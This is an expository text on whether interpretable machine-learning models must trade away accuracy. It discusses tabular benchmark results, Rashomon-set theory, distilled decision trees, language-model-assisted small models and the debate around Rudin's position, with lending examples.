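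In some applications, the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models is too small to matter. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared methods for finding people with heart disease from survey answers. An explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, scored 0.8430, and the best opaque model scored 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine processed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the opaque model took 19 minutes.

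On other data, interpretable models do lose accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model reached an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The additive model put 10% of pairs of a positive and a negative case in the wrong order, compared with 8.3% for the opaque model, so it made about 20% more ranking errors.

*TabArena* gives the broadest current comparison. Its developers examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training cases each. They rate methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the full leaderboard of 99 methods as of October 2026. The last column below gives improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's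 error on a dataset is lower than the listed method's, averaged over all datasets.

| Method | Kind | Elo, all | Elo, categories | Elo, quantities | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3 | foundation model | 1,626 | 1,626 | 1,807 | 11.7% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
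| Explainable boosting machine | additive | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | many trees | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | weighted sum | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

The explainable boosting machine rates above the random forest, which is not interpretable, and well above the linear model. CatBoost would be expected to beat the explainable boosting machine on 70% of all datasets. The figure is 64% when the task is to predict a category, such as "repays" or "defaults", and 89% when it is to predict a quantity, such as a price. Additive models are therefore at a greater disadvantage when a lender wants to predict the size of a loss than when it only wants to predict whether there will be one.

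Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, and they make the margins look larger than they are. Calculated from improvability scores, the explainable boosting machine's error is roughly 5% higher than CatBoost's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. These figures are approximate, because averages of percentages don't convert exactly, and the benchmark's error measures aren't simple counts of mistakes.

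Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3 are tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. They take the whole table of past cases and the new case as input, and make a prediction without further training. When *TabArena* started in 2025, foundation models led only on smaller datasets. They now hold the top places overall, so the accuracy gap between interpretable models and the best opaque ones has grown. An additive model that was as accurate as the common methods of 2024 could be well behind the leaders of 2026.

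The leaderboard doesn't limit the size of the additive models, and the table's entries, except for the foundation models, combine several tuned versions of each method. Averaging the scores of additive models gives another additive model, but averaging their probabilities generally doesn't, so a single readable model may do slightly worse. With default settings, it has an Elo of 1,192. None of the 99 methods is a single decision tree. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets and 41 methods, covers important cases such as predicting a later period from an earlier one, but it includes no single trees or additive models.

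The best recent evidence on single trees comes from *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The methods included optimal sparse trees, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression were the most accurate at predicting quantities. The methods that explicitly minimized model size took much longer to train.

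Simplifying an additive model need not reduce its accuracy much. *BAM* (2026) adds up functions of pairs of features and restricts each function to a simple formula. Its accuracy was similar to that of standard additive models and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs. However, John (2025) warns in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that different sets of graphs can produce the same predictions, and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable.

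Some researchers are trying to make foundation models easier to interpret. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the graphs of an additive model in one pass. Kernel regression, the approach in the paper's title, predicts an outcome by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A lender using it could show an applicant which past borrowers were given the most weight, but a neural network would still have computed those weights.

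### Many models that are almost equally accurate

In 2022, Semenova, Rudin and Parr gave a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Let L(f) be the share of cases that model f gets wrong, and let f* be the best model in some large class F. The Rashomon set contains all the models that do nearly as well:

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ},

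where θ is a small allowance, such as one percentage point. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

If the ratio is large, the set probably includes a simple model. Suppose that one model in 10,000 belongs to it and that F contains 50,000 small trees. If those trees were a random sample of F, the chance that none of them belonged to the set would be

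(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.007.

At least one small tree would almost certainly be nearly as accurate as the best model. But if only one model in a billion were that accurate, the chance of finding one among the small trees would be about 1 in 20,000.

Because small trees are not a random sample, they can all share a weakness, and then the argument fails. One example is the earlier task of deciding whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no inputs are "yes". If every combination of inputs is equally likely, a tree that checks at most nine inputs on each path is right exactly half the time, no matter how many larger models solve the task perfectly. Semenova and colleagues therefore also considered the stricter condition that every good complex model has a simple one close to it. The sloping boundary between loans and refusals meets this condition, since a tree with 50 leaves gets within 1% of it.

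The argument also concerns only whether a simple model exists, and finding one can take a long search, as it does for optimal trees. A large Rashomon set has a drawback, because its models can yield different explanations for the same decision.

The ratio is hard to compute for most classes of model, but it may be large if quite different methods reach similar accuracy. Semenova and colleagues found in their experiments that methods tended to do so when the ratio was large. The survey data on heart disease fit this pattern, with boosted trees, neural networks and an additive model all scoring within 0.001 of one another.

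Noise helps to explain which tasks are like this. In a 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues argued that noisier outcomes tend to lead to larger Rashomon ratios. Suppose a complex model captures the true pattern perfectly and a simple one captures it in 90% of cases, so the gap is ten points. Now suppose that chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. The complex model is right 70% of the time, and the simple one is right

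0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of the time. The gap has shrunk to four points. Whether a person is arrested or misses a loan payment depends on many things that no table records, such as an illness next spring. A photograph of a handwritten digit, on the other hand, usually leaves little doubt about which digit it is, so noise can't hide a simple model's shortcomings.

### When a restriction costs accuracy

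In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020), Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy analyze the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without defining interpretability. They assume that somebody has already decided which models count as interpretable. Enforcing interpretability then means searching only that subset, instead of the full class, for the model that fits the training data best.

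Call the best model in the full class h* and the one that training actually finds ĥ. Let g* and ĝ be their counterparts in the interpretable subset, and let L be each model's error on new cases. The cost of the restriction is

L(ĝ) − L(ĥ) = [L(g*) − L(h*)] + [L(ĝ) − L(g*)] − [L(ĥ) − L(h*)].

The first bracket is the accuracy lost because the subset excludes better models. It can be zero but never negative. The other two measure how far training falls short of the best available model because the sample is limited. This shortfall is usually smaller for the interpretable subset, since there are fewer models to confuse with one another. Restricting training to the subset therefore reduces accuracy only when the first bracket is larger than the difference between the two shortfalls.

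The invented figures below show how the answer can change with the amount of data.

| Error | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of its kind | 12% | 10% |
| Shortfall with 1,000 past loans | 1 point | 4 points |
| Result with 1,000 past loans | 13% | 14% |
| Shortfall with a million past loans | 0 points | 0.1 points |
| Result with a million past loans | 12% | 10.1% |

A lender with 1,000 past loans would do better with the tree, and one with a million would do better with the network. Neither result shows whether there is a trade-off in general.

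Tabular foundation models weaken the case for using simple models on small datasets. They have already learned from other tables which patterns are likely, so they lose less accuracy when data are scarce. Consistent with this, Erickson and colleagues found that tabular foundation models were strongest on small datasets, where restricting the choice to simple models should have helped most.

### Trees for images

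In images, the first bracket is large. Frosst and Hinton tried to narrow the gap in 2017 with *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Each question in their tree takes a weighted sum of all the pixels and turns it into a probability of going right:

p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of pixel values, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the probability changes smoothly with the weights, the tree can learn by the same methods as a neural network.

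One decision tree learned from images of handwritten digits labelled with the correct answers. Another learned to reproduce a neural network's probabilities, a method called distillation. The probabilities contain information that the correct answers don't, such as that a certain 7 looks a little like a 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, correct answers | 94.45% | 555 |
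| Soft tree, distilled | 96.76% | 324 |
| Neural network | 99.21% | 79 |

Distillation removed about 40% of the tree's errors, but the distilled tree still made four times as many as the network. It was also not very readable, because each path had eight questions and each question used a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. A person can display the weights as a picture and see roughly which strokes they respond to, but can't follow the calculation by eye.

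Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan, Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoided the loss of accuracy by keeping an ordinary image network and replacing only its last step with a tree. The tree might first separate animals from vehicles, and then cats from dogs. Wan and colleagues reported that these trees matched or beat modern networks on standard sets of photographs. But the accuracy comes from the opaque part of the model, as it does in a concept bottleneck. Each decision depends on the network's hidden state, so a reader can see that the model chose "animal" but not what in the photograph led to that choice.

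### Language models that build small models

A language model can also help to build a small model and then play no part in its predictions. Chandan Singh and colleagues did this for text in 2023, under the name Aug-imodels. Their additive version scores a text by adding up a contribution from each short phrase:

score = b + w · φ(phrase 1) + w · φ(phrase 2) + …

Here φ(phrase) is the list of numbers that a language model computes for the phrase on its own, and w is a list of learned weights. Their product is a single number for each phrase, fixed after training, so developers can store all of these numbers in a table. To classify a new text, a program looks up the text's phrases and adds their numbers to get a score. If the stored number for "missed payments" is 0.8, the phrase adds exactly 0.8 to the score.

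The tree version starts with a question about a key phrase, and the language model adds similar phrases to it. A test for "missed payments" might also cover "late payments" and "in arrears". Both versions classified texts more accurately than the same kinds of model built without a language model. The additive version could outperform GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, although GPT-J is weak by today's standards.

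The phrase table explains each score exactly, but it limits what the model can express. If an applicant writes that "the missed payments described above were my brother's", the table still adds 0.8 for "missed payments". Only a phrase long enough to include the correction could offset the 0.8, and training data would rarely contain the same long phrase twice.

Later methods have a language model propose the features. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng and colleagues use a statistical procedure to decide which of the proposed concepts to keep. They report better results than other interpretable methods on images, text and tables, and than opaque models in some settings. A small readable model makes the final prediction, but a language model has to determine whether each concept applies to each new case, so the concept values are as opaque as those in other concept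 bottleneck models.

A language model can also write the whole small model. Knauer and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write decision trees for tabular tasks without any training data. On some small datasets, these trees were more accurate than trees learned from the data. The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues suggests that the language model's outside knowledge reduces the shortfall from limited data, as pretraining does for a tabular foundation model. People can read the resulting tree, and it makes predictions without the language model.

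None of these methods yields a small readable model that comes close to a large network at recognizing objects from raw pixels, transcribing speech, translating, answering open-ended questions or writing software. A list of indicative phrases may be enough to classify a text into a few categories, but writing text requires choosing each word from tens of thousands based on all the words before it, and no short tree or set of graphs has the capacity for that. Networks with concept layers can do some of these tasks, but they are large networks in which only the final part is readable. Rules that follow a knowledge graph can answer questions, but only about facts in the graph.

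### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is a more careful claim than the debate about it suggests. The recidivism and heart-disease results prove her right, because a few examples of equal accuracy are enough to show that the trade-off is not necessary. She is also referring to data with meaningful features, such as age or income, rather than raw pixels.

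Some of Rudin's critics make a similarly limited claim. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, argue that interpretable models present "real trade-offs" and that choosing one may sometimes mean accepting lower accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere. The *TabArena* results support this claim. Yet Babic and Cohen share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", and would rather openly acknowledge the loss of accuracy.

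The main disagreement is over what developers should assume before measuring anything. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that wants developers to prefer transparent models by default. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz question the wider assumption that trade-offs in machine learning are unavoidable and that only value judgments can resolve them.

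Rudin also argues for starting with an interpretable model because developers can find and correct its mistakes more easily. A developer who sees that a heart-disease model relies on a question about heart medication will realize that the answer gives away the diagnosis. The screening study's title suggests how much this can matter, since it attributes differences in reported accuracy to leaked answers rather than the kind of model. Benchmarks such as *TabArena* can't measure this advantage because they run every method automatically on data that people have already checked. But a developer can also use the interpretable model to find and fix problems in the data, then train an opaque model on the cleaned data, so the interpretable model may still be less accurate.

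Defenders of opaque models reply that users can have both accuracy and explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turned post hoc explanations into predictors and found that they were nearly as accurate as the opaque model. It concludes that users of an accurate opaque model with explanations lose little of the information an interpretable model would have given them. The result is evidence that the explanations contain most of the information needed to predict outcomes but, as with the imitation of COMPAS, it doesn't show that they identify the factors the opaque model used.

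How much this dispute matters to a lender depends on the size of the accuracy gap. Suppose an opaque model would misjudge 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and an additive model would make 5% more errors, or 50 more. Because the additive model shows applicants exactly what counted, some who lost points for a debt they had already repaid will notice and ask for a correction. If these corrections reverse more than 50 wrong refusals that would otherwise have stood, the lender makes fewer mistakes with the additive model, even though its predictions are less accurate. With a gap of 20%, corrections would have to reverse more than 200.
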